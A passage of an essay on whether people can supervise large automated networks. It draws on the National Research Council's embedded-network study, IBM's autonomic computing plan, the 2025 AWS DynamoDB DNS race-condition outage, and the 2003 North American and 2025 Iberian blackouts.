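That solution requires extra machines and messages, and many embedded networks have little power or bandwidth to spare. The National Research Council pointed out that silence is ambiguous in these networks too, because battery-powered parts switch off from time to time to save energy. A monitor that treats every silent part as broken will raise false alarms.

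### Testing what owners keep changing

The committee cited a common rule among hardware and software designers: "If you didn't test it, it doesn't work." Microprocessor companies typically had one tester for every two designers, and many software projects had one tester per programmer. Even so, the worst flaws tended to appear only when someone combined several features or used them in unusual ways.

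Existing methods also required engineers to know all the components of a system. The National Research Council doubted that they would still know them all more than a few months after installation, because owners would upgrade some nodes and add others from another vendor. Adding one device to a building with 40 creates 40 new pairs of devices that nobody has tested together. Repeating the full safety analysis after each change would be impractical. The Council gave the example of telephone switching systems, which engineers tested about as rigorously as anything in existence, but which still suffered severe outages when companies brought new software online.

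One defence is to keep systems apart. Cars of the 2001 model year contained between 20 and 80 microprocessors, generally on two separate networks. One network ran the engine and brakes, and the other ran things like the door locks and music, so trouble in the second could not reach the first. But many manufacturers wanted cars to warn them of faults before the faults occurred. The warnings would come from the first network, and the phone that could transmit them was on the second, so there was pressure to join the two. The National Research Council expected very large systems to grow in this way, as people combined small ones without anyone planning the whole.

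### Reliable and unsafe

The committee defined safety as the ability to operate without causing an accident or an unacceptable loss, which is not the same as reliability. A lift that often fails to leave the ground floor is unreliable but harmless. A system that always follows its specification is still dangerous if the specification is wrong, and according to the National Research Council, the software had followed its specification in almost all accidents involving computer-controlled systems.

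Antilock brakes illustrate the difference. Their designers made them feel like ordinary brakes so that drivers would need no training. But on a slippery road, a driver should pump ordinary brakes and not antilock ones. The committee wrote that this misleading resemblance had led to serious accidents, even though the brakes were not defective.

The committee pointed out that making a system more reliable can make it less safe, because a breakdown at least stops a dangerous machine. It was describing systems in general, but the point matters particularly for networks. Designers make a network reliable by letting its parts take over from one another, so it may also keep running when an overseer switches some of them off.

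### The operator who is out of practice

Designers tend to automate what is easy and leave the rest to people, and the National Research Council observed that the rest is often the critical part. Automation also tends to fail when conditions are complex and dangerous, when several things break at once, or when the situation is new. The person who then has to take over has not been doing the routine work, and Bainbridge's irony of automation concerns the skill that person loses. The committee emphasized that even a highly skilled operator needs time to work out what state the system is in, and may not have enough.

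Suppose a water tank will overflow 15 minutes after a valve sticks. An operator who has been adjusting the flow all morning notices within a minute and shuts off the supply two minutes later. Another operator, who knows the plant equally well but has left the flow to the computer, needs 5 minutes to notice and 12 more to work out which valve is stuck, so she is two minutes too late. Linking machines makes her job harder because she has more machines to check before she understands the problem, and tight coupling leaves her less time to find the fault.

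Much of the National Research Council committee's evidence came from aviation, where pilots had become managers of automatic systems. The committee wrote that the design of the automation had confused the pilots in all the recent Airbus accidents and some of the recent Boeing ones. Those accidents don't show how many others the automation prevented, and the committee accepted that automation had eliminated some operator errors. But pilots are also a favourable case for human oversight, since they train for years and know they are in charge of a machine. The committee expected many users of embedded networks to have little training, and some not to know that the network existed.

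In a footnote, the committee speculated that operating such a network might be more like "participating in a confederation" than running a machine. The operator would be an "influencer" without absolute control, because slow communications or the network's other deadlines could delay a command. The committee suggested that researchers learn from the telephone network and the power grid, where specialists had studied the operator's work closely.

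### Can people supervise what they no longer do?

Tennenhouse and the committee agreed that people couldn't take part in every decision. Tennenhouse concluded that people should supervise from above instead. The committee's account of operators shows how that arrangement fails, because supervisors who stay out of the routine work lose track of the system's state, which they need to know in an emergency.

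Tennenhouse still held his view in 2003, when he, Want and Pering compared it with IBM's plan for self-managing computers in *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing*. They wanted the user to stay out of the loop as much as possible until the system needed guidance on critical decisions. But the committee expected the user to be least prepared at those moments.

Want and colleagues gave the example of a central heating system with settings for different times of day, which runs unnoticed until somebody feels cold and overrides it. Supervision from above works well here because everyone in the house can feel whether the heating is right, the temperature changes slowly, and a mistake usually does little harm. A network of trading programs or power stations may have none of these advantages. Want and colleagues admitted that extending the example to more complex systems was "quite a challenge",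 because most decisions are not a choice between too hot and too cold.

Keeping people in the loop may be worse than placing them above it, as Tennenhouse proposed. A person who must approve every action of a machine that acts a thousand times a second will either make it useless or approve without looking. The National Research Council had no method for keeping people in the loop of such a machine either. It asked designers to automate what operators most need help with, instead of whatever is easiest, and it wanted systems to warn users when safety margins were shrinking. Both measures would help a supervisor above the loop. It is still disputed whether engineers can summarize a large network well enough for a person to regain an understanding of it in time. Tennenhouse treated this as a research problem, while the Council's committee reported limited success from attempts to solve it in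 aircraft through better displays, training and procedures.

They also left open who would be responsible for the damage. Tennenhouse wrote that "delegation, safety, and accountability" were beyond the scope of his article. The National Research Council listed liability among the issues that deserved far more attention than it could give them.

### Predictions that later events can test

Most of these forecasts have no date. Tennenhouse gave one for robots, writing that they "might outnumber humans by only thousands to one over the coming decade". Taken literally, this meant trillions of robots by 2010, which did not happen, but he may have meant that robots would outnumber the people supervising them. The table restates the main predictions and suggests evidence that would support or weaken each one.

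| Prediction | Made by | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting embedded devices will multiply the internet's nodes about 50-fold | Tennenhouse | Connected devices outnumber PCs and servers by about 50 to 1 | The ratio settles far below 50 |
| Many trillions of agents will interact | Tennenhouse | Counts of active agents pass several trillion | Agents become common but their number levels off in the billions |
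| People will be unable to follow machines individually | Tennenhouse | Overseers must rely on totals, samples and general rules | Overseers follow each machine and step in before harm occurs |
| Networks will behave in ways nobody designed | National Research Council | Harm occurs although every machine meets its specification | Investigators trace the harm to one machine that broke its specification |
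| False data will do more damage than silence | National Research Council | Working machines spread the damage by acting on one part's wrong data | Other parts detect the wrong data and isolate its source |
| Changes by owners will cause failures that testing missed | National Research Council | A failure follows an addition or upgrade that had passed its own tests | An ordinary test of the new part would have revealed the flaw |
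| Operators will recover the picture too slowly | National Research Council | Operators understand the problem only after the chance to stop it has passed | Operators who had left the work to machines still understand it in time |
| Naively built networks will seem to work, then prove hard to withdraw | National Research Council | An old weakness surfaces when people already depend on the network | Owners can replace or disconnect the network cheaply |

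Accidents can show that these things happen, but not how often, because hardly anyone investigates a network that is working. The committee also left large financial systems out of its study because their computers are generally not built into objects with some other purpose. It therefore did not claim to forecast a market crash, though a crash can still be used to test its reasoning.

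## IBM's plan for self-managing computers, and the Amazon outage of 2025

The National Research Council's committee doubted that people could supervise very large networks. In the same year, IBM proposed giving most of the supervision to machines. Paul Horn, its head of research, told the National Academy of Engineering in March 2001 that complexity had become the computer industry's greatest obstacle, and in October he issued a manifesto. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* (2001) credited him with the term "autonomic computing", after the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and digestion without conscious effort. Computers would likewise run and repair themselves, and people would only set their goals.

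IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic computing*, warned that there would not be enough skilled people to keep the world's computers running. It cited estimates that supporting a billion people and millions of businesses online would take more than 200 million IT workers. AT&T had faced a similar problem, and in the 1920s it introduced automatic switching, which let it connect more telephones without running out of operators. IBM thought that hiring more people would not be enough, because linked systems called for responses "faster than any human can deliver". In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), Ganek and Corbi added that operator error caused about 40 per cent of computer outages. They blamed the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds rather than the operators' training.

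IBM wanted to hide this complexity from users. According to the manifesto, the best measure of success would be customers who thought about their computers as rarely as they thought about their heartbeat. Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing* (2002) reported that the Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson was uncomfortable with hiding so much from operators and wanted engineers to be able to reach and understand a system's inner workings. His group built an email system with an "undo" feature that recorded all activity, so an operator could rewind to before a mistake, correct it and replay what followed. The disagreement matters most when the automation fails and operators who are out of practice have to take over.

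### Machines that manage machines

Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), worked out the plan in more detail in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, which described four kinds of self-management. In self-configuration, a new component registers itself and the rest of the system adjusts to it. In self-optimization, the system keeps tuning its own settings, which can number in the hundreds for a large database. Self-healing means finding and repairing faults, and self-protection means defending the whole system against attacks and cascading failures that self-healing has not stopped.

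They gave the example of an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses the logs and a map of the modules' dependencies to identify which of the three caused the error, and sends a report to a human developer. The system has healed itself in the sense that the accounts are right again, but a person still has to correct the module.

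Kephart and Chess called the basic unit an autonomic element. It consists of an ordinary component, such as a disk or a database, and an "autonomic manager" that controls it through a repeating cycle of four steps. The manager of a slow database might monitor its response times, analyse them and find that one disk is overloaded, plan to move some files to another disk, and execute the plan. It then monitors the response times again to see whether the move helped. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the database and its surroundings.

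These elements would deal with each other as suppliers and customers. Unlike an ordinary program, an element would refuse a request that conflicted with its own goals, so the elements would have to negotiate. In the simplest arrangement, a supplier would have to serve its customer for as long as it had the resources. In a more complex one, they might exchange several rounds of offers on price, speed and priority. Each would then check that the other kept the agreement, and could demand a penalty or end the agreement if it didn't. Elements could also find new partners through a directory, without a person making or approving the connection, so an administrator's diagram of the system might be out of date within minutes.

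People would supply only the goals. In one of the manifesto's examples, they tell the system to watch competitors and adjust prices and supplies if those competitors are winning in some market. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Computers would first collect information, then offer advice, and later make small decisions as people came to trust them. People would end up above the loop, in Tennenhouse's sense.

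### The difficulties that IBM's researchers admitted

Kephart and Chess wrote that it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. They suggested running a new element alongside trusted ones that did the same job. This would test the element under current conditions, but not under conditions that had not yet occurred.

They thought diagnosis would become "both easier and harder". It would be easier because an element with a failing supplier could switch to another without finding out what was wrong. But people would sometimes need to know why several elements were failing, preferably without shutting everything down, and that would require tools that didn't yet exist. Switching suppliers can also make these failures harder to diagnose. If twenty elements switch from a faulty storage unit to a second one without alerting anyone, the first visible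 symptom may be an overload on the second unit, which has nothing wrong with it.

Kephart and Chess also worried about mistakes in stating goals. They expected automation to reduce the number of human errors but "greatly magnify the consequences" of errors in the goals. Suppose an administrator tells a system to minimize storage costs and forgets to say that it must keep the backups. A technician given that order would probably ask about the backups, but a thousand elements might delete them overnight. Kephart and Chess warned that such an error would be very hard to trace, because goals affect the machines' behaviour only indirectly. They wanted systems to reject dangerous or inconsistent goals. They added that an attacker who altered a high-level goal would gain far more power than one who broke into an ordinary system.

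A system of well-designed elements might not settle down. When each element learns or optimizes, it changes the conditions to which the others have adapted, so they adapt again. Two programs might each send their traffic along whichever of two lines is less busy. If both start on the first line, both switch to the second because it is empty, and then both switch back for the same reason. This can continue indefinitely even if nothing outside them changes. Kephart and Chess wrote that there were "no guarantees of convergence" for such systems, and that nobody had a practical method for deriving rules for the parts from the behaviour people want from the whole.

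Two years later, Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, identified cooperation between elements as the main new problem. Companies had been making individual databases and servers more self-managing for decades, but each product expressed its goals in its own way, and those goals were often incompatible. A database might maximize the number of queries it answered, while the business cared much more about some queries than others. Kephart compared a collection of perfectly self-managing elements to a pile of neurons, which isn't a brain until they are properly connected. The National Research Council had similarly argued that a system can be unsound even when its parts are sound.

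### How an address record became empty

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, runs the kind of automation that IBM had in mind. On the night of 19 October 2025, part of that automation failed in northern Virginia, AWS's largest region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS Deals with a Major Outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat.

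The failure began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates its name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, machines that distribute requests among servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and programs update them automatically.

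A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and repeatedly writes a new plan, which lists the ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the DNS Enactor, copies the plan into the directory. Together they carry out the four steps of IBM's cycle, though they follow fixed rules and don't negotiate. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres, all doing the same work, so that losing one would not stop the updates.

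An automatic transcript of a talk by DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, which Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, gives details missing from the summary. An Enactor had to lock a name before changing its record, so only one Enactor could change the record at a time. The sequence below uses plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110. It checks once that this plan is newer than the one in force, and starts working through the list of names.
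2. A fails to get a lock several times in a row because another Enactor holds it. It waits between attempts and falls behind.
3. The Planner keeps writing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 145, quickly applies it to every name, and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its check is now out of date, so nothing stops it.
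5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The main name now has no addresses at all.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. If A had been a little faster or B a little slower, B would have overwritten the old plan and nobody would have noticed.

The next plan should still have repaired the record soon afterwards. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could return to it. There was now no plan to point to, and the code couldn't handle that. Because the system applied either all of an update's changes or none, every Enactor's updates failed. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed, each of which engineers had added to make the system more reliable: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing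 updates and the rollback feature.

People therefore had to repair the record by hand. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers identified the DNS records as the source at 12:38 am. Howard said that hundreds of alarms had gone off for his team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it among the others. The plans had long random identifiers, which suited machines but confused tired people. Many of the repair tools also failed because they needed a working Enactor. Engineers restored the records at 2:25 am, and by 2:40 am customers' computers had discarded the empty answers they had stored.

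### How the failure outlasted its cause

By then DynamoDB had been unreachable for almost three hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half hours, about four fifths of it after the database was working again. The table gives AWS's times for the main services and durations calculated from them.

| Service | Trouble | Pacific time | Duration | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | No address for new connections | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | 2 h 52 min | Restored the DNS records |
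| EC2 (rented servers) | New servers failed to start or had no network connection | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | 14 h 2 min | Limited requests and restarted the managing computers |
| Network Load Balancer | Healthy machines went in and out of service | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | 8 h 39 min | Switched off automatic removal |
| Lambda (runs customers' programs) | Errors and delays | 11:51 pm to 2:15 pm | 14 h 24 min | Restored a failed subsystem and limited requests |
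| Redshift (data analysis) | Some customers couldn't query their data | 11:47 pm to 4:05 am on 21 October | 28 h 18 min | Stopped a backlog of replacement jobs from growing |

Servers that customers had already started on EC2 kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones. A managing program holds a "lease" on each physical server, and a server without a lease can't accept new work. The program needs the DynamoDB database to renew the leases every few minutes, so they gradually ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable.

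When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Suppose it can renew 100 a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. Every attempt succeeds if 400 servers are waiting, but if 10,000 are waiting, most attempts expire before their turn and rejoin the queue, so the manager can stay fully occupied without the queue ever getting shorter. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and began selective restarts at 4:14 am. The manager had restored all its leases by 5:28 am.

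The recovery then caused trouble elsewhere. EC2 started new servers faster than another program could send them their network settings, so some could not communicate at first. These servers failed the load balancers' health checks, then passed as the settings arrived. The self-healing system kept taking healthy machines out of service and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checker, which triggered another automatic response that removed even more capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. Redshift had a similar problem, because it tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired and then had to wait for EC2 to supply new ones.

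False information also locked customers out of AWS's support centre. The centre had moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the program that supplied account details if requests to that program failed. But the program returned invalid answers instead, and the centre turned away legitimate users. The National Research Council had warned that a part that sends wrong data can do more harm than one that sends nothing.

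*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) calls the DNS defect only the trigger and attributes the scale of the outage to deeper weaknesses. AWS's timeline supports this, since EC2 took eleven more hours to recover after people had corrected the empty DNS record that started the event.

### Would people have done better?

People could not do this work fast enough. An engineer who changed one DNS record every ten seconds would need more than three weeks to change 200,000, and AWS needs to move traffic away from a failing data centre much faster than that. The Enactors had used their locking method for years, and the automation normally handles failed machines without customers noticing.

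People also make mistakes. In February 2017 an AWS employee following an established procedure mistyped part of a command. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the command removed far more servers than intended, which disrupted the company's main storage service. Putting a person back in control of the records would therefore exchange one risk for another, though one outage of each kind can't show which kind is more common.

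The 2025 failure still required more than one Enactor. A single Enactor that finished each plan before starting the next could not have overwritten a new plan with an old one in this way, but updates would have stopped whenever it broke down. AWS added copies to prevent such stoppages, which made the race condition possible.

The failure was less clearly emergent in the strict sense, where the fault can't be found in any one part. After the outage, AWS's engineers wrote a formal model of the system and applied model checking to it. Howard said that the original design was correct, and that small later changes to the code had introduced the race. Someone who compared the code of a single Enactor with the design could therefore, in principle, have found the defect. But the defect had no effect until two Enactors and a clean-up ran in a particular sequence, and Howard said an ordinary test might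 run a million times without producing it.

Outsiders could find the race too, once they knew roughly where it was. Younas (2025) set out to reproduce a simplified version with a model checker, working from AWS's public description, and acknowledged the benefit of hindsight. For such checks to prevent the next outage, engineers would have to repeat them each time they changed the code, which the National Research Council had considered impractical. AI may reduce the work. AWS's engineers used Amazon Q, its AI assistant, to help write the model and compare it with the code, and it found differences that had led to the race. It also picked out an event more than a minute after the outage began that turned out to be an effect and not the cause, so people still had to check its work.

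AWS's decision to switch off the automation afterwards is the strongest evidence in favour of human oversight. Its engineers knew there was a race condition but not exactly how it worked, and it could have struck any region. They finished switching off the Planner and Enactors worldwide at 5:38 am and didn't have them running again everywhere until 28 October. The existing records kept working in the meantime. AWS could leave the automation off because it installs spare capacity weeks or months ahead, so it didn't urgently need new plans. In this respect, AWS's system was easier to oversee than the nervous system IBM had taken as its model, which doctors can't switch off for a week to study.

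Howard said that most of the plans came from routine changes that could safely have taken hours, and that with fewer plans the race would never have come to light. AWS could therefore make such races rarer by sending routine changes through a slow process and keeping a fast one for emergencies. But engineers might then discover only in an emergency that the fast process had stopped working.

AWS is also dividing DynamoDB into isolated "cells", each with its own name and DNS management, so that an empty record would cut off only some of a region's customers. This adds complexity, and may bring more small outages but fewer large ones. For the load balancers, AWS chose a simpler remedy, a limit on how much capacity each one can remove when health checks fail. The limit acts as a circuit breaker, preventing a load balancer from removing too many servers whether or not they are actually faulty.

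## The North American blackout of August 2003

Amazon owned the machines at the centre of its 2025 outage, so its engineers could switch off the faulty automation everywhere. No company or government had that kind of control over the power grid of eastern North America. On 14 August 2003, a series of failures in northern Ohio spread through the grid and cut off power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

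The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from telephone recordings, computer records and simulations, in places to a fraction of a second. It concludes that people could have prevented the blackout, and shows that many of the automatic devices that spread it were working as intended.

### How a relay disconnects a line

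A protective relay automatically disconnects a power line when measurements at its end of the line suggest a fault, such as a short circuit through a tree. It does this by opening a switch called a circuit breaker. Each breaker isolates one piece of equipment, unlike the automatic halts in financial markets, which can stop trading everywhere at once.

A short circuit makes the current rise and the voltage fall. The most common kind of relay therefore divides voltage by current and disconnects the line if the result, called the apparent impedance, is too low. It has three settings, or zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and has no delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, with a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the far end of the line. It is a backup, so the relay first waits a second or two for equipment closer to the fault to act.

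A heavily loaded line can give a relay the same reading as a distant short circuit. If the voltage falls to 80 per cent of normal while the current doubles, the apparent impedance falls to 40 per cent of normal, even though there is no short circuit. A relay set to act below 50 per cent will then disconnect the line, without any information about where its load will go next.

### Two control rooms with the wrong picture

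The electricity company FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), monitored FirstEnergy's area and 36 others. MISO used a program called a state estimator, which combines measurements with a model of the grid to estimate the flow on each line. Another program then simulated the loss of particular lines and warned of overloads.

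At about 12:15 pm the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements, because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, corrected the model, forgot to turn the runs back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered at about 2:40 pm that they were still off. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and disconnected, so the model was wrong again. An engineer suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service. MISO had no usable simulation until 3:41 pm, after telephoning PJM, the neighbouring coordinator responsible for the line. The loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and contributed to the blackout only because it made MISO's model wrong.

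FirstEnergy's alarm software gave its last valid alarm at 2:14 pm. It then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 2:41 pm the server running it failed. The system automatically moved the software, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server by 3:08 pm and believed they had solved the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again, and the operators did not yet know that the alarms had stopped.

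### An hour of losses in Ohio

FirstEnergy had been importing extra electricity since 1:31 pm, when a large generating unit at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, went offline. Between 3:05 and 4:06 pm, the company lost four major lines that supplied the Cleveland and Akron area. A line's rating is the load its owner considers safe, and some lines also have a higher emergency rating.

| Time | Line | Load when it disconnected | Reason |
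|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05:41 pm | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of its rating | Tree |
| 3:32:03 pm | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of its rating | Tree |
| 3:41:35 pm | Star–South Canton | 93% of its emergency rating | Tree |
| 4:05:57 pm | Sammis–Star | Above 120% of its rating | Relay acted without a fault |

Lines sag when a heavy load heats them, but the first line to fail was carrying less than half its rating. The Task Force blamed trees that had grown too tall. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry.

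Each line that failed pushed power onto others. When Hanna–Juniper failed, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from about 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating. Smaller lines began to fail at 3:39 pm, many after sagging into something beneath them, and FirstEnergy eventually lost sixteen of them. The extra load then fell on Sammis–Star. Nothing touched that line, but its high current and low voltage brought the apparent impedance within zone 3 of its relay, which disconnected it.

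### Why each loss endangered the remaining lines

Electricity divides among all the available paths, with more flowing where the impedance is lower, so operators can't send it down a chosen line the way a telephone exchange routes a call. When a line disconnects, its load moves immediately to the other lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

Suppose three identical lines bring 180 megawatts (MW) into a city, and relays disconnect any line carrying more than 100 MW. At first each line carries 60 MW. If a tree disables one, the other two carry 90 MW each and the city still has power. If a second line then fails, the whole 180 MW moves to the last one. Its relay disconnects it, which protects the line from damage but cuts off power to the city.

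| Lines in service | Load on each line | Most the lines could carry in total and still survive losing another |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 MW | 200 MW |
| 2 | 90 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 180 MW, so it disconnects | 0 MW |

After the first loss, operators should therefore cut the flow into the city from 180 MW to 100 MW. They can do this by increasing production at power stations inside the city or by disconnecting some customers (load shedding). But they will do so only if they know that a line is out of service. The two remaining lines are within their limits, so measurements of those lines alone don't reveal the danger.

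The industry's central safety rule, N-1, required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any one line or generator. After such a loss, they had at most 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. FirstEnergy's grid stopped meeting the rule when the Harding–Chamberlin line failed at 3:05 pm, but its operators did nothing because they didn't know the line had failed. The next major line failed 26 minutes later, so an operator who took the full 30 minutes would have been too late. The rule works best when failures are unrelated, but these lines were exposed to the same heat and weak wind, and the trees near them were cleared on the same schedule.

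The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could still have averted the blackout by shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed. That was about an eighth of the power its customers were using. The company had no automatic scheme for this and could disconnect few customers remotely. Operators may also hesitate to cut off hundreds of thousands of people to prevent something that might not happen. The Task Force recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation.

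### How the blackout left Ohio

For about three minutes after the Sammis–Star line disconnected, the grid settled each time it lost another element. Then two more major lines in Ohio failed, at 4:08:59 and 4:09:06 pm, and power for Cleveland and Toledo began to flow through Michigan instead. Relays cut the main lines across Michigan between 4:10:36 and 4:10:38 pm. A fraction of a second later, another relay cut Cleveland's last major line to Pennsylvania.

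The only large route left for power to reach Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland ran through New York and Ontario, around the north of Lake Erie. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. Little more than a second later, 2,100 MW was flowing the other way. Voltage and frequency swung so violently that generators disconnected to avoid damage, leaving less power for the customers still connected. By 4:13 pm more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

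Relays disconnected thirteen other important lines in the same way as Sammis–Star, some of them on zone 2 settings that worked like zone 3. All the relays acted according to their settings. The Task Force thought that if the relays had not disconnected them, overloaded lines might have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, which might have given operators time to shed load. One smaller line did last about 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. Engineers could reduce this problem by design, and many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on their high-voltage lines. But a relay that tolerates more load may also fail to react to a real, distant fault.

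The blackout only partly fits the National Research Council's prediction that harm would come from machines that all met their specifications. FirstEnergy's alarm software was defective, and the trees under its power lines had grown too tall. But the local failure became a regional one because of relays that were working correctly. Each relay protected its own line or generator, and nobody had coordinated their settings to protect the grid as a whole.

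Disconnection also stopped the disturbance from spreading south or west, once relays had separated the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid. The blackout affected about a tenth of that grid's total load. Most of New England separated with enough generation to keep its lights on. High-voltage lines had carried the failure from Ohio to New York, but areas with many of them withstood the surges better, because each line had to absorb less.

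### Operators who trusted a silent alarm

FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings by phone. At 2:32 pm American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company, called to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for this and found nothing wrong. AEP called again at 3:19 pm and got the same answer. One of AEP's technicians had confirmed the event at the site, but AEP dismissed some of its own readings as a "fluke". At 3:35 pm the operator of a nuclear plant reported sharp voltage swings, then called twice more within 11 minutes.

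The National Research Council had warned that silence in a network of devices is ambiguous. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Most of their system was still collecting accurate data, but without alarms they would have had to search through many screens to find the relevant readings. Unlike many other control rooms, theirs had no wall map of the grid. Some paper charts still scrolled, but the pens drew flat lines.

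At 3:42 pm an operator finally told the technicians that nothing was updating, but he and his colleagues still did not see how serious the situation was. They kept separate handwritten logs, worked partly in separate rooms and rarely passed on what callers had told them. At about 3:56 pm one of them, still thinking the trouble lay elsewhere, said in a call, "AEP must have lost some major stuff." None of them had experienced a major disturbance or trained on a simulator, so they were at least as unprepared as the out-of-practice operators the National Research Council had described.

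### Many organizations and no overall view

Different organizations owned and supervised different parts of the grid, but electricity flowed between those parts. MISO oversaw FirstEnergy and PJM oversaw AEP, although the two companies shared lines. At 3:35 pm AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Neither knew that the Hanna–Juniper line had failed three minutes earlier. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the staff checked why this one was so large, and Star–South Canton failed while they were discussing it. The cut would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

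The utilities and grid operators used different limits for the Sammis–Star transmission line. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load, while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076. When PJM warned at 3:56 pm that the line was overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm it.

MISO had data from FirstEnergy's area but couldn't use it well. When the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, MISO's screens showed that switches had opened, but not that a major line was lost. MISO learned of the loss that evening. It also lacked clear authority, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have put the company fully under MISO's direction. The Task Force held that MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

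Assigning responsibility was easier because the industry had written down each organization's duties. The Task Force used "cause" to mean failures by those whose job was to anticipate and deal with such problems, so it didn't have to blame whoever owned the last relay to act. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body that set the standards, found seven violations by FirstEnergy and the coordinators. But the standards were voluntary, and NERC had no power to punish anyone.

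### Too fast for people

Faster operators could have helped during the hour before Sammis–Star failed, but not in the final minutes. Thousands of events occurred between 4:10:36 and 4:13 pm, and the Task Force concluded that people can't stop a cascade once it has started. Simulating one second of the cascade took the investigators 240 separate steps, and when the report appeared nearly eight months after the blackout, they had simulated events only up to 4:10:40 pm.

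Seven months before the blackout, the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that attacked a flaw in Microsoft database software, had also spread faster than people could respond. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one copy would become 1,024 in 85 seconds. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Joy had considered this kind of runaway copying on networks a nuisance. The blackout spread without any copying. When an overloaded power line is disconnected, the remaining lines have to carry more power, whereas disconnecting an infected computer protects the other computers.

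### Binding rules, better monitoring and the Iberian blackout

The most important of the inquiry's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. The two governments extended the inquiry's mandate by a year to make sure companies and regulators acted on its advice, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The US Congress provided for mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first took effect in 2007.

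Monitoring has improved too. In 2003 some control systems took several minutes to collect a round of measurements, and investigators struggled to match records from different companies. Grid operators have since installed instruments that use satellite time signals to measure voltage and current at distant places at the same instant, many times a second. The readings let operators see disturbances outside their own area. This addresses the outdated data and limited views of 2003, but does little to help human operators during a cascade that lasts three minutes. Responding that quickly requires better relay settings and automatic load shedding.

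On 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it Europe's most significant power system event in over two decades (*28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). The final report of an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, published in March 2026, attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators (ENTSO-E, 2026). The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

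The physical problem in Iberia was different from the one in Ohio, where lines had suffered from heavy loads and low voltage. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel considered the failure to control excessive voltage a key factor. But automatic protection can spread both problems. When voltage is too high, generators disconnect to prevent damage. If some of them had been holding the voltage down, it rises further, and more generators disconnect.

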